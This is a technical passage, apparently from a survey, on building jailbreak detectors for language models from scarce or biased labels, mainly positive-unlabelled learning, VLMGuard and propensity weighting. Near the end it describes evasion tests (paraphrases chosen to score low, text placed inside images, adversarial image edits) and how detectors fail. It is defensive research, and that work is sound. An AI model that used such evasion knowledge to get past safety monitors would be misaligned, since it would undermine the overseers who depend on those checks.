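Self-training can still work. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) retrained a detector each week on its own labels and cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a 0.1% false positive rate. However, about one in six prompts in their data was a jailbreak.

### Safeguards

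Given the two error rates above, the simplest precaution is to accept only the classifier's confident benign labels, which are almost all correct, and to limit the malicious class to examples that people have confirmed. The spy technique and the iterative SVMs do this in their first step. However, the classifier then gets no new examples of attacks, so it learns about attacks only from the confirmed set.

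A developer who does want pseudo-positives can set their number. Bekker and Davis describe an iterative SVM that sets its threshold in every round to match a desired ratio of the classes. With π at 0.1%, the loop would accept only the 1,000 highest-scoring prompts per million. This prevents the growth from 1,899 pseudo-positives to 5,900, but the accepted prompts may still be wrong, and if the estimate of π is twice the true value, the loop accepts twice as many. Re-scoring the whole pool each round also lets a prompt lose an earlier label, which keeps early mistakes from becoming permanent.

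Having people check the new positives before adding them to the training set is better than either. Reading the 1,899 flagged prompts takes about 32 hours and yields 900 confirmed attacks, while finding that many by reading prompts at random would take some 15,000 hours. The other 999 flagged prompts become verified benign examples, and these are the most useful kind because the classifier gets them wrong. The 100 attacks that scored low stay in the pool, though.

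## What can be learned from known attacks alone, or from unlabelled data alone?

The methods described so far need both confirmed attacks and an unlabelled pool, and some developers have only one of these. Anyone can download a collection of jailbreaks, but privacy rules may prevent a team from using its logs. A new service may have plenty of traffic and no confirmed attacks.

### Known attacks alone

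The probability that an input x is malicious is

Pr(y = 1 | x) = π · p₊(x) / p(x),

where, as before, p₊(x) is how common x is among attacks and p(x) how common it is in all traffic. A collection of attacks gives information about p₊(x) only.

Suppose a service has a million prompts, of which 0.1% are malicious. The word "write" appears in 30% of attacks and 20% of all prompts, so a prompt containing it has a 0.15% chance of being malicious. An odd stock phrase appears in only 5% of attacks, but 50 of the 60 prompts containing it are attacks, so a prompt with the phrase has an 83% chance of being malicious. A developer who has only the attacks would see just the 30% and the 5%, and would conclude that "write" is the better warning sign.

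One-class models are fitted to examples of a single class. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schoelkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) describes how to find a simple region that leaves out a chosen share of the data, say 5%. If a developer fits such a region to typical attacks, about 95% of new attacks should fall inside it. The share of benign prompts inside could be 0.1% or 60%, and the developer can't tell which from the attacks alone.

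Searching for prompts that resemble known attacks works better, but only for near copies. A jailbreak text several hundred words long almost never appears in a harmless prompt, so p(x) is tiny and the ratio is high regardless of the other traffic. A search loose enough to catch rewordings also catches harmless prompts on the same subjects, and p(x) starts to matter.

Unlabelled traffic helps to set the cut-off for a similarity search. If the search flags 300 of a million logged prompts, its false positive rate is at most about 0.03%. If it flags 30,000 and about 1,000 of the million are attacks, at least 29,000 of the flagged prompts are false positives. A developer who counts flagged prompts is already using the unlabelled data to estimate p(x), and might as well train on it.

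### Benign data alone

In novelty detection, the developer models ordinary inputs instead of attacks and flags whatever looks unusual. The simplest version for language models is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, describes filters that flag any prompt above a set perplexity. These filters suit attacks that contain strings of gibberish, but they miss attacks written in fluent prose.

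*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) explains when it is best to flag unusual inputs. The best detector at any false positive rate flags the inputs with the highest ratio p₊(x)/p₋(x), where p₊(x) and p₋(x) are how common x is among attacks and among benign inputs. A novelty detector flags rare inputs, so it ranks by 1/p₋(x) instead. The two rankings agree if attacks are spread evenly over everything that benign users send. If they are not, the novelty detector can do arbitrarily badly.

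In chat traffic, attacks cluster. In the earlier example, requests framed as fiction make up 20% of attacks but only 0.4% of traffic, so they are 50 times as common among attacks as in traffic overall. Suppose prompts in Icelandic make up 0.01% of traffic and include no attacks. A detector that scores prompts by rarity would rate the Icelandic prompts 40 times as suspicious as the fiction requests.

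Rarity also depends on the units of measurement. *Relative Novelty Detection* (Smola, Song and Teo, 2009) tries to remove this dependence by comparing the data with a reference sample. Suppose 10% of prompts have between 100 and 200 characters and 5% have between 10,000 and 20,000. The long prompts are 200 times rarer per character, but only twice as rare on a logarithmic scale, where each range is one doubling. The ratio p₊(x)/p₋(x) does not change with the scale.

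Even a perfect model of benign inputs does not show which unusual inputs are malicious. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ordinary data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2. Under a perfect model of the ordinary data, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, and flagging the most unusual values gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging the largest values gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing on which side the outliers lie. In the paper's tests on image models, restricting a standard detector to the most relevant features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The features that helped with one kind of outlier hurt with others, and nobody could have picked them without examples of the outliers.

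Blanchard and colleagues' remedy is to add an unlabelled pool, since

p(x)/p₋(x) = (1 − π) + π · p₊(x)/p₋(x).

The left side increases with the ratio on the right, so a classifier trained to separate verified benign inputs from the pool ranks inputs in the ideal order, and the developer does not need to know π. This is positive-unlabelled learning with the classes swapped. It needs more data when attacks are rare, because the bound on the extra share of missed attacks contains a factor of 1/π. Ignoring constants, the bound for a linear classifier on nine features with a million inputs in each sample is about 0.24 at a prevalence of 10%. At 0.1% it is about 24, which guarantees nothing because the share cannot exceed 1.

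Despite these objections, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that guardrails should learn what is safe and flag the rest. They took about 40,000 safe prompts from public instruction collections, used three text-embedding models to measure how close a new prompt is to them, and fitted a one-class model to those measurements. The table gives the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

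| Harmful examples | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Six sets of toxic or hateful text | 2% to 19% |
| AdvBench | 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 45% |
| HarmBench | 59% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 68% |
| BeaverTails | 88% |

The detector did best on text that looks least like an instruction to a chatbot. Several of the hateful-text sets consist of social media posts, and in every test the safe prompts came from the instruction collections, so the detector may partly have recognised where a text came from. It struggled with harmful requests in ordinary wording, such as those in MaliciousInstruct, though it did well on attacks rewritten as innocent-sounding study questions, flagging only 4.4% of safe prompts while catching 95% of the attacks.

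Ganguly and colleagues say that results depend entirely on choosing the safe examples carefully. When they used a data set whose "safe" half contained profanity, neither their method nor any rival did much better than chance. A developer without verified benign prompts would have to use raw traffic as the safe set, and attacks common in that traffic would then count as typical.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a more specific notion of what is unusual. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, and its internal representation may start out near those of harmful prompts and drift towards benign ones as it passes through the model's layers. The detector learns normal paths from benign prompts only and flags prompts whose paths are unusual. On one Llama 2 model it caught 95% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts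 and 2% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. The 2% is impressive, but in a million prompts containing 1,000 attacks, the 5% would mean about 50,000 false alarms for 950 attacks caught. The method also relies indirectly on known attacks, because its designers chose what to measure after studying jailbreaks.

### VLMGuard: a detector from unlabelled prompts

Fang and colleagues' VLMGuard, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026, starts with no labelled examples of either class. It trains a detector on a pool of prompts to a model that takes images and text, using the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

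1. Run each prompt in the pool through the model and record the activations at the last token in one layer, as a vector f.
2. Subtract the pool's average vector μ.
3. Find the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the centred vectors vary most, with a standard procedure called singular value decomposition.
4. Score each prompt by how far it lies from the average along the top k of these directions:

 κ = (1/k) · Σⱼ λⱼ · ⟨f − μ, vⱼ⟩²,

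 where ⟨f − μ, vⱼ⟩ is the prompt's position along direction j, and λⱼ is larger for directions with more variation.
5. Label prompts that score above a threshold T as malicious and the rest as benign.
6. Train a small neural network on these pseudo-labels, and use it as the detector.

The reasoning is that attacks are rare, so the average of all prompts is close to the average benign prompt. Benign prompts lie near this average and attacks lie far from it, so the attacks spread the data out in their direction.

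Fang and colleagues built pools from public benchmarks, keeping all the benign prompts and adding enough malicious ones to make up 0.1% to 10% of each pool. The main tests used 0.5%. The detectors that use activations ran on two small open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC in three scenarios, each named after the data sets it combines.

| Detector | JailBreakV and GPT4V-Caption | VLGuard and MLLMGuard | VLGuard and MSSBench | Average |
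|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMGuard, Qwen | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| VLMGuard, LLaVA | 0.966 | 0.919 | 0.905 | 0.930 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.942 | 0.864 | 0.876 | 0.894 |
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA | 0.903 | 0.889 | 0.865 | 0.885 |
| Perplexity filter, Qwen | 0.848 | 0.542 | 0.520 | 0.637 |

HiddenDetect also uses activations, but needs extra material such as hand-written refusals. VLMGuard averaged 0.930 on LLaVA, matching the 0.928 of a detector trained on fully labelled data. It reached 0.882 when only one of about 1,300 prompts in the pool was malicious. A detector trained on the VLGuard and MLLMGuard pool scored 0.948 on the JailBreakV scenario, whose attacks were not in its training data, compared with 0.981 for a detector trained on that scenario.

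The comparison with GPT-5.4 slightly favours VLMGuard, because the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for the probability that a request would lead to a harmful answer without telling it what the benchmarks count as harmful. Their examples of malicious prompts include requests for medical treatment advice and for financial advice based on an advertisement, which a sensible judge might not flag.

### Do attacks set the main direction?

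The argument for VLMGuard depends on attacks shaping the directions of greatest variation. The paper's own appendix shows how hard that is when they are rare. If Δ is the distance between the average attack and the average benign prompt, the attacks add

π(1 − π)Δ²

to the variance along the line joining the two averages. Everything else, such as topic, length, phrasing and the kind of image, contributes the variance within each class.

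If distance is scaled so that the within-class variance is 1 in its most variable direction, a wide gap of Δ = 5 between the class means adds 0.12 to the variance along the gap when the prevalence π is 0.5%, and 0.025 when it is 0.1%. The main direction of variation would then mostly reflect style or subject matter. Fang and colleagues prove that the top direction lines up with the attacks if π(1 − π)Δ² is at least twice the within-class variance. Meeting that condition requires a gap of 20 standard deviations at 0.5% and 45 at 0.1%, and almost any method would find attacks that far from the benign data.

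They answer that the method uses several directions, and the attacks need only show up somewhere among them. They measured how much of the line between the two averages the top directions capture. In pools with 0.5% malicious prompts, the top three captured 56% to 65% and the top ten 80% to 89%. With 5% malicious prompts, the top three alone captured 80% to 94%. These results support the method at 0.5%, but the share captured falls as attacks become rarer, and the measurements do not go down to 0.1%.

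High capture also has two possible causes. The gap between attacks and benign prompts may be very large, or attacks may differ from benign prompts in ways that benign prompts already differ from one another, so that benign prompts at the far end of their range get high scores too. Fang and colleagues saw the latter when they translated benign prompts into another language and back. This changed the wording but not the intent, yet the projection scores rose and overlapped much more with those of attacks. They added the small network for this reason, and it kept the two groups further apart.

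Most of the prompts pseudo-labelled malicious were benign. In a pool of 1,281 prompts from VLGuard and MSSBench, six were malicious. The threshold picked out 20 prompts, five malicious and 15 benign. If it picked out the same fractions of malicious and benign prompts from a million prompts containing 1,000 attacks, the malicious group would contain about 830 attacks and 11,750 benign prompts. Surprisingly, the network still reached 0.920, and it is not obvious why.

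Some of the results do not fit the explanation. When half the pool is malicious, the overall average lies midway between the two classes, so distance from it gives attacks no advantage. In the formal bound, the term that favours attacks is multiplied by 1 − 2π, where π is the malicious share of the pool, so the factor is zero at 50% and negative at 90%. Yet AUROC was 0.949 at 50% and 0.958 at 90%. This could happen if attacks are more varied than benign prompts, or if the labelled examples helped.

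The result with a single malicious prompt raises the same doubt. A network can learn very little about the 515 varied attacks in the test set from one malicious prompt among 1,276. Most of what it learned must have come from how benign prompts differ from each other, so at that prevalence VLMGuard is close to a novelty detector. With the number of malicious prompts held fixed, adding benign traffic lowered AUROC from 0.978 with 100 benign prompts to 0.941 with 600 and 0.920 with 1,275. Fang and colleagues suggest filtering out benign prompts from time to time, but a developer who could do that reliably would have little need for the detector.

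### Labelled examples and benchmark sources

VLMGuard learns from an unlabelled pool, but as tested it also used labels. The researchers chose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T using 100 labelled prompts. They describe this set as about 0.6% of the pool, which is true only of the largest pool, with 16,103 prompts. The other two contained 981 and 1,281 prompts, of which four and six were malicious. If even a tenth of the labelled prompts were malicious, the researchers had more labelled attacks than either of these pools contained. None of their baselines is a classifier trained on the 100 labelled prompts alone, which would show how much the pool adds.

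The threshold seems not to matter much. AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every threshold that put at least 60% of the pool on the benign side. Where in the network the activations come from matters more. A layer's full output worked best for Qwen, and the output of its attention step worked best for LLaVA. Fang and colleagues used the better choice for each model in their main results, and the test scores in this comparison are the same ones they report as their headline results. With the full output, LLaVA's average would have been 0.885, slightly below GPT-5.4's.

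In the JailBreakV scenario, all the malicious prompts come from a jailbreak collection and all the benign ones from a collection of image captions, so a detector could score well by telling the collections apart. Even the perplexity filter, which was near chance elsewhere, reached 0.848. In the VLGuard and MLLMGuard scenario, only the malicious class includes prompts from a second source. In the third scenario, the benign prompts probably include harmless ones from MSSBench, because there are 1,911 of them and VLGuard, the only source named in the text, has 1,581.

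To check for this, the researchers tested on VLGuard alone, where both classes come from the same source. VLMGuard scored 0.911, against 0.841 for ASTRA, another detector that reads activations, and 0.688 for HiddenDetect. This is good evidence that VLMGuard does more than tell sources apart. The harmful and harmless halves of a benchmark may still be written in different styles, though, and only a test on real traffic would rule out that explanation.

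They also added 200 harmless exam-style questions with images to the pool and another 200 to the test set. The detector gave these questions low scores, even though by one measure they differed from the usual benign prompts more than the attacks did. This is reassuring about false alarms but odd given the theory, because 200 unusual prompts should have pulled the main directions towards themselves far more strongly than six attacks.

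A service that handles only text should expect weaker detection. When Fang and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-VL with a text-only model of the same family, AUROC on VLGuard and MSSBench dropped from 0.920 to 0.797. The same text model scored 0.628 when asked to judge the prompts directly. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because harm in these benchmarks often depends on the image.

### Strict thresholds and deliberate evasion

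The appendix also reports that on VLGuard and MLLMGuard with Qwen, recall was 74.5% at a 1% false positive rate and 33.3% at 0.1%. Catching 95% of attacks meant flagging 10.8% of benign prompts. In the running example of a million prompts with 1,000 attacks, precision at these three settings would be about 7%, 25% and 0.9%. The result at 0.1% is unreliable because the test set has only 558 benign prompts, so staying under that rate means having no false alarms.

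The tests with attackers who know about the detector are harder to interpret. In one, the researchers produced 20 paraphrases of each malicious prompt and kept the five that VLMGuard scored lowest. These still averaged 0.89, compared with 0.64 for HiddenDetect and 0.63 for ASTRA. Average scores mean little without the benign scores, though, because each detector has its own scale. In another test, they moved the harmful instruction into the image as printed text, and AUROC was 0.957, higher than for unaltered attacks. Every attack then had the same short written instruction and the same plain white image, which probably made the attacks easier to detect.

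In the most demanding test, an attacker with full access to the detector made small changes to the image to lower the detector's score. VLMGuard's AUROC fell to 0.824, while ASTRA and HiddenDetect fell to 0.558 and 0.489, about chance. Fang and colleagues recommend using VLMGuard as one layer among several, with people reviewing what it flags. It adds only about a quarter of a millisecond per prompt if the developer can read the main model's activations.

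### The same recipe for hallucinations

VLMGuard's method comes from *HaloScope* (2024), which used it to detect hallucinated (made-up) answers from language models. HaloScope estimated which unlabelled answers were truthful and which were hallucinated, then trained a classifier on those estimates. It beat earlier methods on several question-answering data sets. The paper leaves open how well such a classifier works on answers that differ from those in its unlabelled pool.

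The variance argument is more plausible for hallucinations, because wrong answers to hard questions are common. If 30% of answers are hallucinated, π(1 − π) is 0.21, about 200 times its value at a prevalence of 0.1%. When attacks are that rare, a developer can better find the direction that separates them from benign prompts by subtracting the pool's average activation from the average activation of some confirmed attacks. The result is (1 − π) times the vector from the average benign prompt to the average attack, so its direction is right and its length is only 0.1% too short, however little the attacks add to the variance. This works only if the confirmed attacks are typical of the hidden ones, and an average over 50 of them will still be noisy.

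## What if the confirmed examples are unrepresentative or wrongly labelled?

Attacks enter the confirmed set because someone noticed them, and obvious attacks are easier to notice. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of public blocklists in computer security, which mostly contain widely known types of malicious data.

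Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 attacks in a million prompts are crude and 500 are subtle, and that no benign prompt resembles either kind. Reviewers confirm half of the crude attacks and 1% of the subtle ones, or 250 and 5 attacks, so the label frequency c is 0.255. A classifier trained to treat the unlabelled pool as benign scores a crude attack at 0.5 and a subtle one at 0.01. Dividing these scores by c, the standard correction under the *selected completely at random* (SCAR) assumption, gives a 196% chance of being malicious for the crude attack and a 4% chance for the subtle one, when both should be 100%.

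With a threshold of 50%, the detector catches every crude attack and no subtle ones, so its recall is 50%. But the developer will measure a recall of 98%, because 98% of the confirmed attacks are crude. The prevalence estimate is wrong for the same reason. Crude attacks make up 0.05% of traffic and 98% of the confirmed set, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a prevalence of 0.051%, about half the true value.

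The ranking is wrong too. If only one in ten prompts of some crude-looking kind is an attack, that kind scores 0.05, five times as high as a subtle prompt that is certain to be an attack.

### Weighting each confirmed attack

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, replace SCAR with a weaker assumption, *selected at random* (SAR). Under SAR, the propensity e(x), the chance that reviewers confirm a malicious input x, can vary, but only with the input's features. Teisseyre and colleagues note that SAR fails if labelling depends on something the data do not record. For example, it would fail if reviewers looked into a prompt because of the account's history but the developer had stored only the text.

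If e(x) is known, a simple weighting removes the bias. For every confirmed attack with propensity e, one expects 1/e attacks of that kind in the traffic, of which 1/e − 1 are still in the pool with the wrong label. So the developer

1. counts each confirmed attack 1/e times as malicious,
2. subtracts it 1/e − 1 times as benign, to cancel its hidden counterparts, and
3. counts every pool input once as benign.

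Write ℓ₁ for the loss when an input counts as malicious and ℓ₀ for the loss when it counts as benign. An attack is confirmed with probability e and stays in the pool with probability 1 − e, so its expected contribution is

e · [ℓ₁/e − (1/e − 1)·ℓ₀] + (1 − e)·ℓ₀ = ℓ₁,

which is what it would contribute with a correct label.

In the example, each crude attack gets a weight of 2 and each subtle one a weight of 100, so the 250 crude attacks count as 500 and the 5 subtle ones also count as 500. The subtracted benign weight is 250 + 495 = 745, which equals the number of attacks hidden in the pool.

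The result is correct on average, but each subtle attack now carries a tenth of all the malicious weight. Reviewers will typically confirm between about three and seven subtle attacks, so the total weight of these attacks will vary between 300 and 700. About once in 150 times, reviewers will confirm none, so there will be no subtle attacks to weight.

Using a wrong propensity ê in place of e multiplies an attack's influence by e/ê. Under SCAR, ê is 0.255 for every attack, so crude attacks count 1.96 times and subtle ones 0.04 times. Bekker and colleagues point out that the propensity has to be accurate only for malicious inputs, since benign inputs are never weighted by it.

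### Where the propensity can come from

The propensity e(x) is easiest to obtain when the developer decides what reviewers read. Bekker and Davis compare this to a hospital with a fixed protocol for testing patients. Suppose reviewers read every prompt that the current detector flags and a random 1% of the rest. If they recognise every attack they read, e(x) is 1 for flagged prompts and 0.01 for the others, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Without the random 1%, e(x) would be zero for every attack the detector misses, and weighting can't make up for a kind of attack that is absent from the confirmed set. Even with the sample, if the detector misses 50 attacks, there is only about a 40% chance that reviewers will read any of them.

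Most confirmed sets have no such protocol behind them, so e(x) must be estimated from the data. The classifier's score estimates the product e(x) · Pr(y = 1 | x), which many different pairs of factors could give. In *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues proved that if e(x) can be any function, it cannot be identified just by assuming that some attacks are unmistakable, although that assumption is enough to identify the prevalence under SCAR. They propose two sets of assumptions that make e(x) identifiable.

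If no input is ambiguous, meaning that each kind is either always malicious or always benign, then Pr(y = 1 | x) is 1 for every attack and the score equals the propensity e(x). This gives exactly the right propensities for the crude and subtle attacks above. But it also implies that any input with a score above zero is an attack, so it doesn't help with a classifier that gives every prompt a small positive score. The assumption also fails for prompts that could come from either a criminal or a security tester.

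**The probabilistic gap.** The alternative is to assume that reviewers are less likely to confirm attacks that resemble benign inputs. *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling* (He et al., 2018) defines the probabilistic gap as the chance that an input is malicious minus the chance that it is benign, so an input with a 90% chance of being malicious has a gap of 0.8. The paper assumes that the propensity, the chance that reviewers confirm an attack, rises with the gap. A classifier that treats the pool as benign scores each input by its chance of being malicious times the propensity. Because both rise together, the classifier still ranks inputs correctly, and only its threshold is wrong. If reviewers confirm 20% of attacks at the point where an input is equally likely to be malicious or benign, the threshold should be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. He and colleagues relabel pool inputs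 on either side of such a threshold and train a new classifier on the result.

This assumption fixes the order of the inputs but not their probabilities. A score of 0.01 could mean a 10% chance of being malicious and a propensity of 10%, or 22% and 4.6%, and Gerych and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such pairs. They therefore assume that the propensity is proportional to the chance of being malicious, e(x) = k · Pr(y = 1 | x), and that some inputs are certain to be malicious. The highest score then equals k, and

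Pr(y = 1 | x) = √(score / k).

The table applies this to the example, where k is 0.5.

| Kind of prompt | True chance of being malicious | Score | Score divided by c | Gap correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude attack | 100% | 0.5 | 196% | 100% |
| Crude-looking, one in ten an attack | 10% | 0.05 | 20% | 32% |
| Subtle attack | 100% | 0.01 | 4% | 14% |

The correction does not help with subtle attacks, because it assumes that inputs more certain to be malicious are more likely to be labelled. Subtle attacks are certain to be malicious, but reviewers seldom notice them. The same is true of attacks in a language that no reviewer reads. The probabilistic gap describes attacks that are hard to tell from benign inputs even in principle, but a safety team also has to worry about attacks that are obvious once someone looks.

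Gerych and colleagues' tests on census data show how much the choice matters. When they assigned random propensities to groups of positives, the method that assumes no ambiguity had an error rate of 35% and the gap method 40%. When they made the classes overlap and let propensity follow the gap, the no-ambiguity method had an error rate of 75% and the gap method 25%. A method that assumed a constant propensity had an error rate of 70% in the first test and 46% in the second.

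### Estimating the classifier and the propensity together

Another group of methods fits a model of maliciousness and a model of the labelling at the same time. Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on only a few known features, such as a prompt's language. Among prompts in one language, every attack then has the same propensity, and the developer could apply a SCAR method to each language separately. That would need unmistakable attacks in every language and enough confirmed examples of each, so they fit both models to all the data at once:

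1. Start with a classifier trained under SCAR and a constant propensity.
2. For each pool input, combine its estimated chance of being malicious, f, with its propensity, e, to get f(1 − e)/(1 − fe), the chance that it is a hidden positive.
3. Retrain the classifier on these probabilities.
4. Retrain the propensity model on the inputs that are probably malicious, to predict which of them have labels.
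5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the propensities settle.

Step 2 accounts for how closely reviewers have looked. If f is 50% and reviewers confirm half of such attacks, the lack of a label lowers the chance that an example is malicious to 33%. If they confirm only 1%, the chance stays at almost 50%.

The procedure can also settle on a propensity of 1 everywhere, which fits the data perfectly but is useless because it implies that every unlabelled input is benign. Bekker and Davis discourage this answer by reducing the propensities slightly in each round. Gerych and colleagues object that many other wrong answers fit the data equally well, and that nothing in the procedure favours the right one.

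Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues proved in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) that if the classifier and the propensity model are both logistic regressions on the same features, only two solutions fit, the true one and one with the two models swapped. In the swapped solution, the "classifier" predicts which attacks reviewers notice, and the "propensity model" predicts which inputs are malicious. To choose between the two solutions, the researchers assume that the classifier's coefficients are larger in total than the propensity model's, so that maliciousness depends more sharply on the features than reviewers' attention does.

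Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, make a similar assumption, that the propensity is a smoother function than the classifier. They take its shape from experiments on human perception, where the chance of noticing a signal rises along an S-shaped curve from a guessing rate to a ceiling. The ceiling is just below 100% because people sometimes miss even a strong signal. This is a reasonable model of a tired reviewer, but not of a review queue filled by keyword search, where the propensity jumps when a keyword is present.

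A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by recording how certain each confirmed label is. The score equals e(x) · Pr(y = 1 | x), so dividing a confirmed example's score by its chance of being malicious gives its propensity. Kumagai and colleagues weight each confirmed positive by its confidence divided by its score and train a ranking with these weights. They proved that the confidences need not be accurate probabilities, as long as they are in the right order.

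They tested this with a biased sample of 25 to 100 labelled positives, a tenth of all the positives in a set of 5,000 examples. Average AUROC on small photographs was 0.864, against 0.837 when they set every confidence to 1 and 0.801 when they treated the pool as benign. The gap method of Gerych and colleagues also scored 0.801, because taking a square root does not change the order of the scores. The non-negative risk estimator, which assumes SCAR, scored 0.482, worse than chance.

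The confidences in these tests came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples, which a developer with 50 confirmed attacks does not have. When Kumagai and colleagues instead took confidences from the average vote of several human annotators, using them changed the score from 0.600 to 0.599 on photographs and from 0.819 to 0.829 on images of clothing. The annotators were nearly unanimous about the positives among the photographs, so those confidences carried little information. The same may be true of confirmed jailbreaks, because reviewers tend to confirm the ones they are sure of.

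In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) propose a labelling assumption and show that it is more general than several common ones. They report that their method predicts better and runs faster than earlier methods.

### Testing whether the labels are biased

Under SCAR (selected completely at random), the confirmed positives look like a random sample of all positives. Methods for biased labels are slower than methods for SCAR, and often less accurate when SCAR holds, so it helps to check whether it does. The 2024 test by Teisseyre and colleagues checks this using a prevalence π supplied by the developer.

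1. Train a classifier with the pool labelled benign, and score the pool.
2. Add the highest-scoring pool inputs to the confirmed positives until the set is as large as π implies. In the chat example, that means adding 745 prompts to the 255 confirmed ones. This set stands in for all the positives.
3. Measure how much the confirmed positives differ from the whole set.
4. Give artificial labels to randomly chosen members of the set, each with probability c, and measure the difference again. Repeat this 300 times.
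5. Reject SCAR if fewer than 5% of the artificial differences are as large as the real one.

Teisseyre and colleagues tried four measures of difference and recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distribution of each feature separately and adds up the results. On seven real data sets, it wrongly rejected SCAR at most 5% of the time.

The test's ability to detect bias varied widely. In one set of experiments, labelling depended on a single feature, so a positive example had a 73% chance of being labelled if that feature was 1 and a 27% chance if it was −1. The test detected this bias 24% of the time on breast cancer data, 41% on small photographs and 100% on banknote data. When the chances were 88% and 12%, it detected the bias 74%, 57% and 100% of the time, respectively. Data that pass the test may therefore still be considerably biased.

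The test suits chat traffic poorly. An overestimate of π often pushed the rate of wrong rejections above 5%, because the stand-in set then contained benign inputs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the 745 highest-scoring prompts would probably include many benign ones even if π were exact. Subtle attacks cause the opposite problem, because they score only 0.01. Crude-looking benign prompts would take their places in the set, so the test would never compare the confirmed attacks with the ones that reviewers overlook. The published experiments also had label frequencies of 0.3 to 0.7, higher than in most safety work. A more direct check is to compare the confirmed attacks with those found in a random sample of traffic, although such a sample contains very few.

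### Benign inputs among the confirmed attacks

All the methods described so far assume that every confirmed positive really is malicious. Shajarisales and colleagues call this the "no false positive" assumption. Under it, reviewers may miss attacks but never label a harmless prompt as an attack.

Suppose reviewers have confirmed 100 prompts as attacks, but ten are benign. The harm depends on which benign prompts they are. In the simplest model, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the class, so every benign prompt has the same chance ε, here 10 in 999,000 or about 0.001%. A classifier with unlimited data would give an ordinary benign prompt a score of 0.00001 and a certain attack 0.09. It would still rank attacks above benign prompts, because the pool contains enough benign prompts like the ten mislabelled ones to outweigh the errors. However, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.99 would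 measure about 0.94, because it ranks the ten benign prompts low and the test counts that as a mistake.

In practice, labelling errors usually depend on the input, since people mislabel prompts that resemble attacks. Suppose all ten wrong labels belong to one type of violent but harmless role-play, which occurs 100 times in the traffic. Reviewers have then labelled 10% of these prompts and 9% of the true attacks as malicious, so the classifier ranks the harmless role-play slightly above true attacks. More data would not help if reviewers keep making the same mistake.

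Weighting by propensity can make a wrong label much more harmful. If one of the five subtle attacks in the earlier example is really a benign prompt, it has a weight of 100, so training will push the classifier strongly towards flagging similar prompts.

**Correcting the loss.** If noise depends only on the class, a correction can cancel it on average. He and colleagues describe positive-unlabelled data as a special case of the label noise problem, and the standard correction, due to Natarajan and colleagues, shows how the two connect. With c as the chance that a malicious input is confirmed, it uses these losses:

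- confirmed input: [(1 − ε)·ℓ₁ − (1 − c)·ℓ₀] / (c − ε)
- pool input: [c·ℓ₀ − ε·ℓ₁] / (c − ε)

When ε is zero, these are the propensity weights above, with e equal to c. With ten wrong labels among the 100 confirmed inputs, each confirmed input has a weight of about 11.1 as a malicious example, for a total of 1,111. Each pool input has a tiny negative weight as a malicious example, and these add up to −111. The two totals sum to 1,000, the true number of attacks.

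The correction spreads the −111 evenly over the whole pool because it assumes that the wrong labels are spread evenly too. If the wrong labels are all on one type of role-play, almost none of the −111 goes to those prompts, and the classifier still flags them.

**Removing suspect examples.** A developer can instead score each confirmed positive with a classifier that did not train on it and discard the lowest-scoring ones, assuming they are mislabelled benign prompts. In the example with crude and subtle attacks, discarding the lowest 2% of the 255 confirmed attacks would remove all five subtle ones. The classifier gives low scores to both mislabelled benign prompts and rare kinds of attack, so removal gives zero weight to the same examples that propensity weighting would multiply by 100. The right choice depends on whether the labels are wrong, which the developer cannot tell from the scores.

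The confirmed set is the only part of the data small enough for a person to check completely. Rereading 255 prompts takes about four hours at a minute each, and sorting them by score first puts the mislabelled and unusual ones at the top of the list.

### Relabelling a public collection

Piet and colleagues had to do this on a larger scale when they built their JailbreaksOverTime data set. One of their sources was JailbreakHub, a public collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 prompts that were labelled as jailbreaks in the collection.

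| Group | Prompts | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play for a single purpose, excluded by keyword | 1,036 | 0 |
| Contained phrases typical of reusable jailbreaks, then checked by hand | 318 | 223 |
| The rest, labelled by hand | 1,320 | 715 |

They give the total kept as 900, although these steps add up to 938. Either way, about two-thirds of the prompts were dropped.

That is not an error rate, because Piet and colleagues kept only universal jailbreaks, wordings that work with any harmful request. They also dropped jailbreaks written for one purpose and plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. JailbreakHub was not designed for training detectors. Some of the dropped prompts were benign or borderline, but the published counts do not separate them from the rest. Still, a developer who used the collection to train a detector of universal jailbreaks would have had mostly wrong labels, and the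 errors would have followed a pattern, since so many of the mislabelled prompts were long role-play stories. A careful search for typical phrases was also unreliable, because 30% of the prompts it found failed the manual check.

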